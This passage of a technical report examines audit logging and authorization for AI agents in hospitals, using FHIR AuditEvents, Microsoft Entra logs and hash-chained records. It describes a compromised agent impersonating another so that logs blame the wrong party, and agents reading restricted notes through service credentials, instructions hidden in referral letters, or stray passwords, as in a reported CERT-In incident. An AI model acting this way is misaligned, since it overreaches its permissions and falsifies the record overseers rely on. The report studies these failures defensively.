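| `act` (the actor) | Not listed |

Audit records must identify the application, which helps when a token has no `act` field. If Dr Osei's impersonation token includes `"client_id": "discharge-agent"`, the log will contain the agent's registration beside her name. When she opens a result on her own screen, the log will identify the ordinary health-record application instead. An investigator can then distinguish the agent's access from hers if the agent has its own registration.

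The missing row for `act` matters when agents share a registration. In the example where a vendor registers both agents as "ward-assistant", the pharmacy's log would contain Dr Osei and "ward-assistant". The token names the medication agent and the discharge agent, but the log would include neither name. A hospital can add `agent` entries for them, since IHE's pattern permits extra parties. A hospital that uses Entra also has to decide how to log `azp`, the field where Entra puts the agent's ID, because IHE doesn't list that either.

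IHE says it omits some fields because the server has already checked them and they have no further value to an auditor. This is a good reason to omit the expiry time but a weaker one to omit the scope, which shows what else the agent could have done with the token. If the authorization server keeps a record of the tokens it issues, an investigator can look up the scope there by `jti`. But IHE intends its fullest pattern for readers who can't look things up elsewhere.

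IHE also offers two shorter patterns. The minimal one keeps the identifiers but omits the user's name and organisation, which the reader has to look up. The other is for opaque tokens, whose contents the logging system can't read. It records up to the last 32 characters of the token, which is enough to group entries that used the same token without storing the whole credential.

#### Where the mapping misleads

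IHE designed the mapping for a person using an application, and some of its fixed values don't fit agents well. For example, IHE requires `requestor` to be true in every user entry. If the runtime made Request 3 with an offline refresh token, the laboratory's log would mark Dr Osei as having started the recheck, even though nobody asked for it.

The standard code for the user's role in the event is "information recipient". This code causes no problems in a log of human logins, but for Request 1 it would wrongly indicate that Dr Osei had received the potassium result.

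When the agent runs the 02:00 recheck under its service identity, both `sub` and `client_id` in the access token are "discharge-agent". Software that copies these fields mechanically would create a user entry that makes "discharge-agent" look like a person. The hospital can omit this optional entry when the two values match, but IHE puts the token's ID there, so omitting it removes the log's link between the recheck and a token. The hospital can instead put the ID in the `policy` field of the application's entry, which FHIR allows but IHE's mapping doesn't mention.

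### Requests 1 and 3 as AuditEvents

IHE's *Example AuditEvent* shows a server's record of an application reading data for a user called John Smith. A record of Request 1 on the same model might look like this, with plain words in place of FHIR's longer codes and structures:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "action": "read",
  "recorded": "2026-12-01T14:01:07Z",
  "outcome": "success",
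  "agent": [
    {
      "type": "application",
      "who": {
        "identifier": "discharge-agent",
        "reference": "Device/discharge-agent-3.2"
      },
      "requestor": false
    },
    {
      "type": "information recipient",
      "who": { "identifier": "dr.osei" },
      "requestor": true,
      "policy": "token-41c7"
    }
  ],
  "source": "laboratory-system",
  "entity": [
    { "type": "patient", "what": "patient-2093" },
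    { "type": "result", "what": "potassium-6618" },
    { "type": "X-Request-Id", "what": "call-9d02" },
    { "type": "clinician request", "what": "request-557" }
  ]
}
```

The recheck at 02:00, made under the agent's service identity, has no user entry:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "action": "read",
  "recorded": "2026-12-02T02:00:01Z",
  "outcome": "success",
  "agent": [
    {
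      "type": "application",
      "who": {
        "identifier": "discharge-agent",
        "reference": "Device/discharge-agent-3.2"
      },
      "requestor": true,
      "policy": "token-b35e"
    }
  ],
  "source": "laboratory-system",
  "entity": [
    { "type": "patient", "what": "patient-2093" },
    { "type": "result", "what": "potassium-6618" },
    { "type": "X-Request-Id", "what": "call-a771" },
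    { "type": "scheduled job", "what": "recheck-204" }
  ]
}
```

FHIR defines all the field names in these records, and IHE defines how to fill most of them. `X-Request-Id` is a label that a program can attach to a web request. IHE recommends copying it into the AuditEvent so that an investigator can match the laboratory's and the runtime's records of the same call.

The hospital has to agree on the rest with its vendors:

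- **The agent's version.** A token normally identifies the agent without its version. Here, each AuditEvent points to a Device, FHIR's record type for equipment and software, which can hold the version.
- **The agent as requestor.** IHE fixes the flag for users but leaves it open for applications. Setting it to true for the recheck makes clear that the software started the work.
- **The token's ID for a service identity.** The hospital has to decide that it belongs in the application's `policy` field.
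- **What prompted the call.** "Clinician request" and "scheduled job" are invented labels. Without agreed labels, one vendor might log the recheck as part of Dr Osei's request and another as routine maintenance.

Later releases of FHIR have a better place for the last item. Their `basedOn` field links an event to the workflow that authorized it and can point to any FHIR record, including a record of a task. IHE's patterns can't use this field yet because they are based on the fourth release, which doesn't have it.

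### Provenance and the data an agent writes

An AuditEvent can record any access, including a read. Provenance records who created or changed a piece of data and what they used. The system that answers a request often creates the AuditEvent, while the application that writes the data prepares the Provenance. HL7's guidance pairs every health record entry with an AuditEvent and adds Provenance when the content is new or updated.

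All four of the discharge agent's requests are reads, so none of them would produce a Provenance record. The discharge summary it then drafts could have one, which might list the agent as author, Dr Osei as the person who checked the text, and the potassium result among the sources. The record wouldn't show that the agent also opened another patient's chart and used nothing from it.

#### HL7's guide to labelling AI's work

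HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* uses Provenance and a simpler label to show when AI has influenced health data. The label is a code, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), in the data's security labels. Every record that AI has produced or altered must have it, even if AI changed only one field, and a second kind of label can mark that field. AIAST doesn't identify the AI system or show how much it contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.

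Provenance supplies those details, but HL7 makes it optional. The guide describes the AI system as a Device with a name and version. The Provenance record can also link to the prompt, the clinical data the system received and a model card (a document on how a developer built and trained a model). Because many labelled records will have no Provenance, HL7 forbids systems from treating its absence as evidence that AI wasn't involved.

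If agents come to draft most discharge summaries, most summaries will carry the label, and the optional provenance details will be more useful. For example, if the hospital learns that version 3.2 of the discharge agent confuses two drug names, it could use those details to find the summaries that version 3.2 wrote, whereas the label would flag every AI-assisted summary.

Provenance could also expose part of Request 2. If the agent used the restricted behavioural-health note in the summary, a complete list of sources would include it. The hospital would have to restrict access to the Provenance too, because the list could reveal the note's existence to people who aren't entitled to know about it. HL7 gives a similar warning about prompts, which can contain patient data.

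#### The guide's status

HL7 had not yet published an official version of the guide when it put the guide to a ballot in January 2026. The ballot text let developers choose between the label and Provenance, but HL7 has since made the label compulsory. In November 2026, the working copy was marked "1.0.0 - STU 1" (a first standard for trial use) but also carried a notice that it was not an authorized publication. A hospital should treat the guide as a draft for now.

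Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) describes a version of it already in use at two German practices with about ten doctors. The software transcribes speech, replaces identifying details, and has a language model suggest entries for the health record. Once a doctor approves the suggestions, the software saves them with Provenance. Malte Sussdorff, the engineer who built it, said that planning the change took about an hour with an AI agent and implementing it took a day.

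At its demonstration on 6 August, the product recorded Provenance, which is optional in the current draft, but not the label, which is compulsory. Sussdorff planned to add the label. The guide gives no instructions for work that passes through several AI systems. Sussdorff handles this by saving the transcript separately, with its own Provenance, before the language model uses it.

This is encouraging evidence that recording AI authorship needn't be expensive. It tells us less about agents like Dr Osei's, because in the German product a doctor approves each suggestion and the records cover what the AI wrote. A hospital that adopts the guide still needs AuditEvents to find out what its agents read.

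### Microsoft Entra in 2026

A hospital that issues tokens through Entra has Microsoft's logs as well as those of its clinical systems. Three are relevant:

- The sign-in log records the tokens that Entra issues.
- The audit log records changes to the directory, such as a new account or password.
- The Graph activity log records calls to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft services such as email.

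None of them would contain Request 1. The sign-in log would show Entra issuing a token for the laboratory system, but only the laboratory's log could show which result the agent opened.

#### Conflicting documentation

In April 2026, Microsoft listed as a known issue that its audit logs did not distinguish agents from other identities. Agent identities appeared as service principals, the account type that ordinary programs use, and agents with their own user accounts appeared as users. In the May version of its FAQ, Microsoft still said that audit logs did not make this distinction by default, and told administrators to look up each account's ID to find out whether it belonged to an agent.

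Microsoft gave a different account on another page from the same month. It described an `agentType` field in the audit log, with values for agent identities, their blueprints and their user accounts, and the value `notAgentic` for identities that are not agents. It also described filters for finding agents in the sign-in log.

#### Two tests in May

Graeber tested the logs in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a series for the security company Red Canary. On 7 May, a test agent using its own identity added a password to a blueprint that belonged to other agents. A security team would want to find this event because a blueprint's credentials work for all of its agents.

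The audit log's `agentType` field was set to `notAgentic`, and the field for the agent's blueprint was empty. A search for changes made by agents would have missed the event. The sign-in log correctly identified the same account as an agent. Graeber described the feature as a public preview and suggested that Microsoft might not have finished it. But six days earlier, Microsoft had written that it was moving the product to general availability.

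The audit entry also had no token ID, so Graeber had to match it to the other logs by the agent's ID and the time. The audit log's time was 59 seconds later than the Graph activity log's, and a busy agent could make many calls within that minute. The Graph and sign-in logs were easier to connect because both contained the token's ID.

The results were better when the agent acted for a user. On 8 May, Graeber had the agent send an email on behalf of a human account. The log from Exchange, Microsoft's email service, contained the agent's ID and the user's address. It also contained a token ID that also appeared in the Graph and sign-in logs, so Graeber could follow the action through all three. The Exchange log gave the IP address of a Microsoft server, but the matching Graph entry gave the address the request came from.

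Even so, no field stated that the agent was acting on behalf of someone. Graeber inferred it from a pair of values in the sign-in log, one showing that an agent had made the request and the other that the subject was not an agent:

| How the agent acts | `agentType` | `agentSubjectType` |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a person | `agenticAppInstance` | `notAgentic` |
| Through its own user account | `agenticAppInstance` | `agentIDuser` |

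When an agent acts as itself, its entries appear in a separate log for service principals. In Graeber's test, those entries had the same two values as entries for an agent acting for a person, so a search has to check both the values and the log they came from.

#### What has changed since

In September 2026, Microsoft's documentation for its Chinese cloud still described `agentType` and the sign-in filters as working features, without warning that the audit log might fill in that field incorrectly. By November, Entra Diff listed new Microsoft instructions for investigating agents' sign-ins, which include matching them with audit logs, so investigators still have to combine logs.

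The field is documented, but Graeber's test shows that its value can be wrong. A hospital can check its own system by having a test agent make a harmless change to the directory and looking at the resulting entry. Until that check succeeds, the sign-in log is the safer place to identify agents. The Graph activity log also needs to be matched with the sign-in log because, according to the May documentation, the Graph log recorded agent identities as ordinary applications.

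Existing alerts may also need to change. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that monitoring rules written before these agent types existed don't recognise them. A hospital could log its discharge agent's sign-ins correctly and still get no alert when the agent behaved strangely.

### Checking a record vendor's log

A privacy officer is most likely to check the health record's own access log, and the vendor largely decides what that log contains. For example, when an administrator maps an outside program to an Epic account, the account identifies the program but can't show which clinician asked for the work. An agent built into the record system may not use an outside connection, so its calls could look different in the log.

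Before buying an agent from Epic, Oracle Health or another vendor, a hospital can ask for sample log entries from three situations: a physician opens a result, an agent opens it at her request, and the agent opens it overnight without being asked. If the first two entries are the same, the log can't show whether she opened the result herself. If the last two are the same, it can't show whether she asked the agent to open it. The samples should come from the log the hospital's own staff will use, since a more detailed log that only the vendor can read wouldn't help a privacy officer much.

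### A minimum record

None of these formats, used with its default fields, captures everything a hospital needs to know about an agent's call. A workable minimum has seven items, all of which fit in an AuditEvent:

| Item | Request 1 | Request 3 | Place in the AuditEvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originating user | Dr Osei | None | `agent` entry for the user |
| Acting agent and version | Discharge agent 3.2 | Discharge agent 3.2 | `agent` entry that points to a Device |
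| Request or task identifier | request-557 | recheck-204 | `entity`, or `basedOn` in later releases |
| Credential used | token-41c7 | token-b35e | `policy` |
| Decision | Allowed | Allowed | `outcome` |
| Target | The patient's potassium result | The patient's potassium result | `entity` |
| Time | 14:01:07, 1 December | 02:00:01, 2 December | `recorded`, plus the time of the event if different |

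An audit record needs separate fields for the originating user and the credential because they can identify different parties. If the agent makes Request 2 for Dr Osei under its service identity, the record should contain her name and the agent's own token. An investigator who sees that combination knows to check whether she could have opened the note herself. IHE's mapping can't produce this record because it takes the user's name from the token, and a service token doesn't contain hers. The runtime has to send her name some other way, such as in the requestor block that HL7 defines for signed authentication requests.

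An empty user field could mean that nobody asked for the work or that a system along the way lost the name. For Request 3, the task identifier "recheck-204" resolves this because it leads to a scheduled job. It can also lead back to the discharge that created the schedule, without listing Dr Osei as the person who asked for the recheck.

The agent's version number should change whenever the vendor changes the model or its standing instructions, because either change can alter which records the agent opens. If the number covered only the application, the hospital could not separate the calls made before a faulty model or instruction update from those made after it.

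If the health record handled Request 2 by silently omitting the restricted note, its log could show a success even though the agent never received the note. The log should therefore record that the server withheld something, using the optional detail that FHIR allows beside the outcome. IHE has a separate pattern for recording decisions based on a patient's consent, in which "success" means the authorization service permitted the access and "failure" means it refused.

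The laboratory system can supply the credential, decision, target and time from its own processing. It needs the agent runtime to supply the version and task identifier, and an older system may have nowhere to store them. In that case, the most useful single addition is the X-Request-Id, a short value that the laboratory stores with each call. The runtime logs the missing details under the same value.

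## Can the record of who acted be trusted?

A log entry with every field filled in can still name the wrong party. For example, an attacker who controlled the agent runtime could send the laboratory system a false version number and task identifier for Request 1, and the system would store them beside accurate details from its own processing. An investigator therefore needs to know where each value came from.

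### Asserted and verified identity

A caller asserts an identity by writing a name in its message, while the recipient verifies an identity by working out the name from a credential that only the named party should hold. For example, if a pharmacy service receives a request containing the line "sender: discharge-agent" and copies that line into its log, the entry records only what the caller wrote. The service could instead look up which agent the accompanying token belongs to and log that name, which the caller can't change by editing the message.

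A single AuditEvent can mix verified and asserted identities. When the discharge agent adds Dr Osei's name to its signed JWT, the agent's own identity is verified but hers is only asserted. Both names could appear in ordinary `agent` entries, where they would look equally reliable. A hospital that logs user names from the agent's JWT should mark them as reported by the agent.

### Who writes the log

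It also matters which software writes the log, because each program sees a different part of the work:

| Writer | What it observes | What the log can lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | The clinician's request, the model's choices and the calls sent | Anything a compromised runtime omits or alters |
| Downstream system | The calls that arrive and its own decisions about them | Who asked and why, unless the caller supplies this |
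| Separate relay | Every message that passes through it | Calls that take another route |

In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) want downstream systems to log each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent", because an agent's own log is weak evidence in a dispute.

A relay receives the messages that agents send each other and forwards the ones that policy allows. If the relay takes the sender's name from the message, its log identifies each sender only by the name that the sender gave, even though agents don't control the log.

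### A test on a clinical research system

Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, found this fault in Connexin, a system they had built for clinical research. In such research, one agent might define which patients belong in a study, another check the definitions of drug exposure and dose, and a third compare the result with a guideline.

The tested version of Connexin had a worker agent, a reviewer agent and a gateway that accepted requests from outside. Each ran in its own container, an isolated environment for one program. A relay carried all the messages between them, checked each one against a list of permitted routes and message types, and wrote the log. Connexin had already passed its own checks of isolation, policy and logging.

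Alzahrani and Alaskar set four requirements, based on guidance about accountability in health care. They then wrote twelve tests in which an attacker had taken over the worker, and ran each test 100 times:

| Requirement | Tests | Successful attempts, baseline | Successful attempts, hardened relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: each agent stays within its approved role | 5 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
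| Attribution: every action is traceable to the agent that took it | 3 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Non-interference: no agent can read or alter another's work | 2 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Protected oversight: agents can't read the log, and data leaves only by approved routes | 2 | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

One attribution test, in which the caller had no credentials, didn't apply to the baseline because the baseline gave its agents none. Of the remaining 1,100 attempts, it blocked all 500 against containment and none of the other 600.

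#### What the baseline log recorded

The worker sent 100 messages impersonating the reviewer, and the relay logged each one with the reviewer as the sender. The relay logged nothing when the worker read messages meant for the gateway. When the worker marked the gateway's messages as handled, so that the gateway would never process them, the relay logged 100 ordinary acknowledgements but not which agent made them.

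An incident reviewer with this log would have investigated the wrong agent's model, instructions and data. Alzahrani and Alaskar consider such a log arguably worse than a missing one, because it leads reviewers to make confident mistakes. On Dr Osei's ward, the same fault could lead the hospital to disable the discharge agent while a hijacked medication agent kept running.

#### The hardened relay

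Alzahrani and Alaskar fixed the faults with about 80 lines of code in the relay and a change to the network settings. Each agent received its own secret token, and only the relay knew which token belonged to which agent. The relay rejected any message whose stated sender didn't match its token. It also rejected repeated requests, let only the owner of a mailbox read or acknowledge its messages, and restricted the log to the system's operator. The containers no longer had a route to the internet.

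The hardened version blocked all 1,200 attempts. For each refused request, the relay logged both the identity it had verified and the one the caller had claimed. All 100 impersonation entries now identified the worker, as did the entries for the refused mailbox reads and acknowledgements. Both identities are worth recording because an investigator can see from a mismatch that one agent tried to pass as another.

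The checks added little delay. For a 1 KB message, the hardened relay took a median of 0.53 milliseconds longer than sending the message directly, compared with 0.29 milliseconds for the baseline relay. Hardening reduced the number of messages the relay handled per second by 17% with a single sender, from 374 to 310, and by 8% with 16 simultaneous senders. Even 310 messages a second is probably far more than a ward's agents would need. Most of the delay came from the agents checking for messages only every half second, so a typical message took 267 milliseconds to reach its recipient.

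#### How far the results extend

The experiment used one host, one relay, two agents and invented message contents, with no language model. The attacker was a script, so the results show what a compromised agent could do but not how often a real one would try.

Repeating a scripted attempt 100 times mainly shows that the result is consistent, since a relay either checks the sender or doesn't. The hardened version passed all twelve tests that had exposed the baseline's faults, which shows that the repairs worked, but other weaknesses could remain. Alzahrani and Alaskar didn't test attacks on the relay itself or attempts to break out of a container. They also note that anyone who could read the relay's traffic could steal the agents' tokens.

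The figures on the hardened log cover refused attempts, but many hospital investigations concern reads that the system allowed, such as Request 1. The attribution requirement covers only agents, so a log could meet it fully without showing that Dr Osei had asked for anything.

The central finding doesn't depend on the size of the experiment, though. A system can enforce its network rules, pass its own tests and still keep a false log. A hospital can put several of the study's review questions to a vendor as they stand:

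- Where does each agent's identity come from?
- Does the log include the verified identity behind refused actions?
- Can agents read the log?
- Has anyone tested the system with a compromised agent?

### Signed and hash-chained records

Even a log that was accurate when the relay wrote it could change later. An administrator might delete an embarrassing entry, or an intruder might edit one. A hash chain, like the one that links McGuinness's actor receipts, makes such changes detectable. The software computes a hash of each record together with the hash before it:

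h(1) = H(record 1)

h(2) = H(record 2, h(1))

h(3) = H(record 3, h(2))

If someone changes record 1, h(1), h(2) and h(3) no longer match. That person could recompute the whole chain, so the software also signs the records with a private key. As with the last hop in an HDP token, nothing later in the chain protects the newest record, so someone outside the system needs a copy of the latest hash.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) combines these techniques in a design for coding agents that could also apply to clinical ones. It adapts passkeys, the login keys that people keep in a phone or laptop's secure hardware and unlock with a fingerprint or face scan. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs the agent's calls. A person uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when its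 authority ends.

Since every call that needs a credential must go through the authenticator, it can record them all without the agent's cooperation. For Request 1, the process would be:

1. The agent asks the authenticator to sign a call to the laboratory system.
2. The authenticator checks the call against the mandate, then signs or refuses it.
3. It writes a record of the agent, the mandate, the action, the target and its decision.
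4. It signs the record with a key that it uses only for evidence and that the agent can't reach.
5. The signed call carries the latest hash in the chain to the laboratory system, which then has outside evidence of the chain's state.

The authenticator also periodically registers the latest hash with a transparency service, which keeps an append-only list and returns a receipt. It changes its evidence key from time to time so that someone who steals the current key can't forge older records. A regular signed signal shows whether the authenticator has stopped running.

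Ganesan calls the records "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof". An administrator can still switch the authenticator off, but doing so leaves a gap that others can prove.

The design labels some records as less reliable. If the agent edits a local file without using a credential, only the agent's runtime can report the edit, so the design marks the record "runtime-reported". The same label would suit the names and task identifiers that a runtime sends to a hospital's laboratory system.

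Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation and reports no measurements, so these are properties of a design. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that it launched the program itself. If malicious software got past that check, the authenticator would sign that software's calls and record them as the agent's.

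### What a signature can't show

A hash chain preserves log entries whether or not they are true. If Connexin's baseline relay had signed and chained its log, the 100 forged messages would still have appeared under the reviewer's name, and an investigator would have had even more reason to believe them. A system therefore has to verify who acted before it records the name, because protecting the log afterward cannot correct a false entry.

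The authenticator writes its record when it signs or refuses a call, before the downstream system answers. For Request 2, it might record that the mandate allowed the agent to read clinical notes, but the health record might then refuse the restricted note. Only the health record's log could show whether the agent received that note.

The records also don't establish what Dr Osei meant. Each signed call has one flag for whether the agent is acting within its mandate and another for whether a person approved that particular action. If her mandate allows the agent to read laboratory results for a day, Request 1 and the 02:00 recheck would both have only the first flag set, so the flags alone can't distinguish the work she asked for from the platform's own. A read prompted by a hidden instruction in a referral letter would also have only the first flag set if it stayed within the mandate.

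The second flag is stronger evidence because her passkey signs a summary of one exact action, and nobody can reuse that signature for another. The flag still doesn't show that she read the summary. To reduce prompt fatigue, Ganesan limits approvals to actions listed in the mandate, but acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people review the prompts carefully.

The mandate could also name someone other than the person who made the request. If a ward manager signed one mandate for an agent that every physician uses, each record would identify the manager, much as a directory entry identifies an agent's sponsor. To identify Dr Osei as the requester, the hospital would need a separate mandate from her or another record of her request.

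### An architecture for comparing records

Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, often called AUDIT, adds that other record. Their September 2026 draft has the user's side, the agent and the downstream system each record its own part of the work. A shared trace identifier links the records, and each one can point to the event that led to it. The draft proposes four types:

| Record | What it would contain for Dr Osei's discharge |
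|---|---|
| Interaction | Her request to prepare the patient to go home, and any later approvals |
| Action | The read of the potassium result, with the agent, the user and the scope |
| Delegation | The discharge agent's transfer of work to the medication agent, with its limits |
| Authorization transition | Each change in permission, such as the grant of a token and its expiry |

An investigator could start from the potassium read and follow the links back to what Dr Osei typed. They could also compare the separate records, and HL7 considers duplicate AuditEvents useful for this kind of comparison.

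Kühlewind and Birkholz explicitly treat the agent as untrusted and the store that holds its records as only partly trusted. They offer two ways to strengthen a record. Attestation provides evidence of which software made the record and how it was configured. A transparency log shows that the record existed at a certain time and hasn't been changed since. Hospitals could use either, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence needs to be.

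The draft still has inconsistencies that affect whether the record can be trusted. One passage has the agent record actions, while others place the records at the boundary where a call takes effect. In the first case, the agent would be describing its own calls. The draft also defines the user as the subject of every token issued for a task, but its sample token puts the agent in `sub` and names the user only in a new `audit` field. A laboratory system that checks the subject's permissions would then check the agent's instead of the clinician's. The field names are placeholders, so the sample may well change.

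#### Where independence runs out

The architecture can't help if a downstream system doesn't record what happened, or if the operators of every part collude to falsify the records. Separate companies seem unlikely to do this, but in a hospital one IT department may administer the agent, the authorization server and the laboratory system, so a single administrator could perhaps alter all three logs. In that case, an outside transparency log would protect the records better than a fourth log in the same department.

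Outside registration reduces privacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let the log hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text kept elsewhere, but the entry would still reveal when an interaction took place.

The interaction record is also evidence only of what someone typed. It can show that "prepare this patient to go home" came from Dr Osei's session, but a person still has to judge whether that request included an overnight recheck.

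#### The IETF's response

Kühlewind (2026) first asked the IETF on 22 May for a "Birds of a Feather" session on the proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Participants in these sessions discuss whether a subject needs its own working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

The session took place later that year, at the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including half an hour for open discussion of scope and charter, and excluded presentations of draft solutions. It listed end users, companies' cloud services, and audio and text conversations as use cases, but not health care.

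Flanagan confirms that the session went ahead but reports no decision. The IETF doesn't appear to have published minutes or a poll result by 5 December 2026. The architecture remains an individual draft, due to expire on 11 March 2027. A hospital could already match separate records, as the draft proposes, but it has no settled format to request from its vendors.

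## How can an agent reach what its user could not?

An accurate log can show that the discharge agent opened a restricted behavioural-health note while working for Dr Osei, but it doesn't show whether she was allowed to open the note herself.

### A definition of a crossing

Let A(p, a, r, t) equal 1 if policy allows party p to do action a on resource r at time t, and 0 otherwise. When a service s carries out action a on resource r at time t for a user u, it is a crossing if the action succeeds even though

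A(u, a, r, t) = 0

Request 2 is a crossing because A(Dr Osei, read, note, 14:02) = 0 and the health record returned the note anyway. If the health record had denied the request, it would have been an attempt but not a crossing. The time matters because permissions change. If Dr Osei moves to another ward at 15:00 and the agent reads a ward 4 chart for her at 15:05, that read is a crossing, even though she could have opened the chart when she made the request.

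*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a similar definition with four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a program has it, the user sends the program a request, and the program uses the privilege as a result. The last condition fits Request 2 well. Dr Osei never asked for the note, but the agent opened it because she asked for a discharge. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the more obvious example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries.

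Both of these definitions require the program to hold the privilege. The definition of a crossing doesn't depend on the permissions of s, so it also covers an agent that gains access with a password it found in a file.

Request 4 is a system-level crossing. Dr Osei has no account in the staff-health system, so A is 0 for every file and action there. Request 2 is a record-level crossing, because she has an account in the health record and can open most of her patient's notes.

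System-level crossings are easier to prevent. A gateway with a list of the systems each clinician uses could refuse Request 4 by checking only its destination. Request 2 goes to the same address as a permitted read of an ordinary note, so the route-level gateways that Oswal and Cadeddu criticize wouldn't help. The component that checks Request 2 needs data on which notes are restricted and who is asking.

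### Reaching data and disclosing it

An agent can access a note without telling the clinician what it contains. Siu and colleagues treat the movement of information separately from whether the agent may act, and require permission for each flow from a source to a destination. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* similarly separates permission to open a document from permission to transmit it.

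| What the agent does | Does it reach the note? | Does Dr Osei learn what it contains? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the note and makes no use of it | Yes | No |
| Reads the note and uses it in her discharge summary | Yes | At least partly |
| Uses a copy it saved while working for a psychiatrist | Yes, but not through the health record | At least partly |

So if the discharge summary draws on the restricted note, Dr Osei has in effect read some of it. This can happen even if the summary never mentions the note. For example, an experienced physician would learn a good deal from a recommendation for weekly mood checks, even with no reason given.

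The psychiatrist was allowed to read the note, and the agent makes no new call to the health record when it reuses the copy. A hospital should apply the original note's restrictions to any copy, so the later use also counts as access the user did not have.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the original case, which involved a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had to save usage statistics in a protected directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there.

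That directory also held the company's billing file. A user who had no permission to change that file named it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler, which did have permission, overwrote it.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and couldn't keep them apart. It should have used the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. Tymshare then let the compiler choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorize its use. With capabilities, the user could have sent debugging output to the billing file only by giving the compiler a capability for that file, which she didn't have.

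An agent that works for Dr Osei under its own service identity is in the same position as the compiler. An on-behalf-of token lets it use her authority for her work. A token restricted to one patient is closer to a capability, because it both identifies the patient and permits the access. The risk returns if the agent runtime holds both her token and a service credential. To make the agent more reliable, a developer might program it to retry with the service credential whenever a call fails. Whenever her token was refused, the agent would then use the service credential to get access she did not have.

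*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three ways agents differ from older deputies. A model's choices depend on its prompt and vary from run to run, authority is spread across people, agents and services, and a malicious request can arrive inside a document. Tymshare's engineers could have examined every place where the compiler wrote a file, but a hospital can't do the same for an agent's calls because a model composes them as it runs.

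### Routes to a crossing

The most direct route is a service identity with broader permissions than the user has, and it doesn't require an attacker. While writing a discharge summary, the model may open a behavioural-health note that the user can't access, because a thorough summary would cover the patient's mental health. A curious clinician could also ask for the note outright.

A scope that grows during token exchange can have the same effect, but only if it exceeds the user's own permissions. Dr Osei can change prescriptions herself, so the medication agent's wider scope wouldn't lead to a crossing. If a nurse who can't prescribe had started the same work, a change to a prescription would have been a crossing. The change would have succeeded if the authorization server had granted the wider scope and the pharmacy service had trusted it without checking the nurse's permissions.

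Access through shared memory is harder to notice. An agent might save what it learned for a psychiatrist on Monday and retrieve it for Dr Osei on Tuesday. The health record can't check or log that retrieval because it receives no call. Bloomberg Law's *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the same risk with databases that supply documents to a model as context, since the answers may contain data the user isn't authorized to see. Ordinary testing can miss the problem because, as Siu and colleagues point out, current benchmarks typically reset the agent between tasks, which removes anything it could have leaked from one user to another.

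Messages waiting for another agent are a similar store. In the baseline relay that Alzahrani and Alaskar tested, a compromised agent could read them without leaving a trace. A safer design would save each item with a reference to its source and check the current user's permissions before reusing the item.

An agent can also ask a second agent with different permissions. Suppose the patient works at the hospital, and the discharge agent asks a staff-health agent about her vaccinations. The staff-health agent is allowed to read those files, so it looks them up and answers. The result is the same as in Request 4, but the staff-health system may log only a routine lookup by its own agent. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models are especially prone to this failure because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

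Instructions hidden in documents can cause an agent to take any of these routes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a user who asks one agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without passing on its read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

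A referral letter might say "include the full psychiatric history". An agent using its service identity could follow that instruction and open the restricted note. If the agent had only Dr Osei's token, the health record system would deny access. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the principle as "Context informs; grants authorize."

Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in a document would be a poor defence, because some instructions are legitimate. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent asked to cook a dish should follow the recipe's instruction to set the oven to a certain temperature. Likewise, a referral letter may properly ask the ward to repeat a blood test.

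### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Asana, which makes project-management software, introduced a server in May 2025 that let AI tools reach its customers' data through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software. On 4 June Asana found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack was involved, and SANS's *NewsBites* attributes the problem to a logic flaw. The server was offline until 17 June.

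Asana said the bug might have exposed data but did not confirm that it had. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, each user's own access scope limited what the bug could expose. The case is still relevant to hospitals because the server worked for many customers at once and had to keep their permissions separate, as a discharge agent shared by six wards must.

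India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed a clearer case on 15 October 2026. AI developers had told it that their models reached live systems at Indian organisations during research and evaluation runs on the open internet. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) reports that the agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read personal data and confidential business records. The agents used credentials left in configuration files and public code, as well as cloud roles with overly broad permissions.

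These were system-level crossings, assuming the people who started the tests had no right to enter those systems. The cases where an agent used a stray credential don't fit the stricter definitions of a confused deputy, because nobody had given the agent that access. A hospital with a pharmacy password in an old configuration file is exposed in the same way, even if it has set its agent's permissions carefully.

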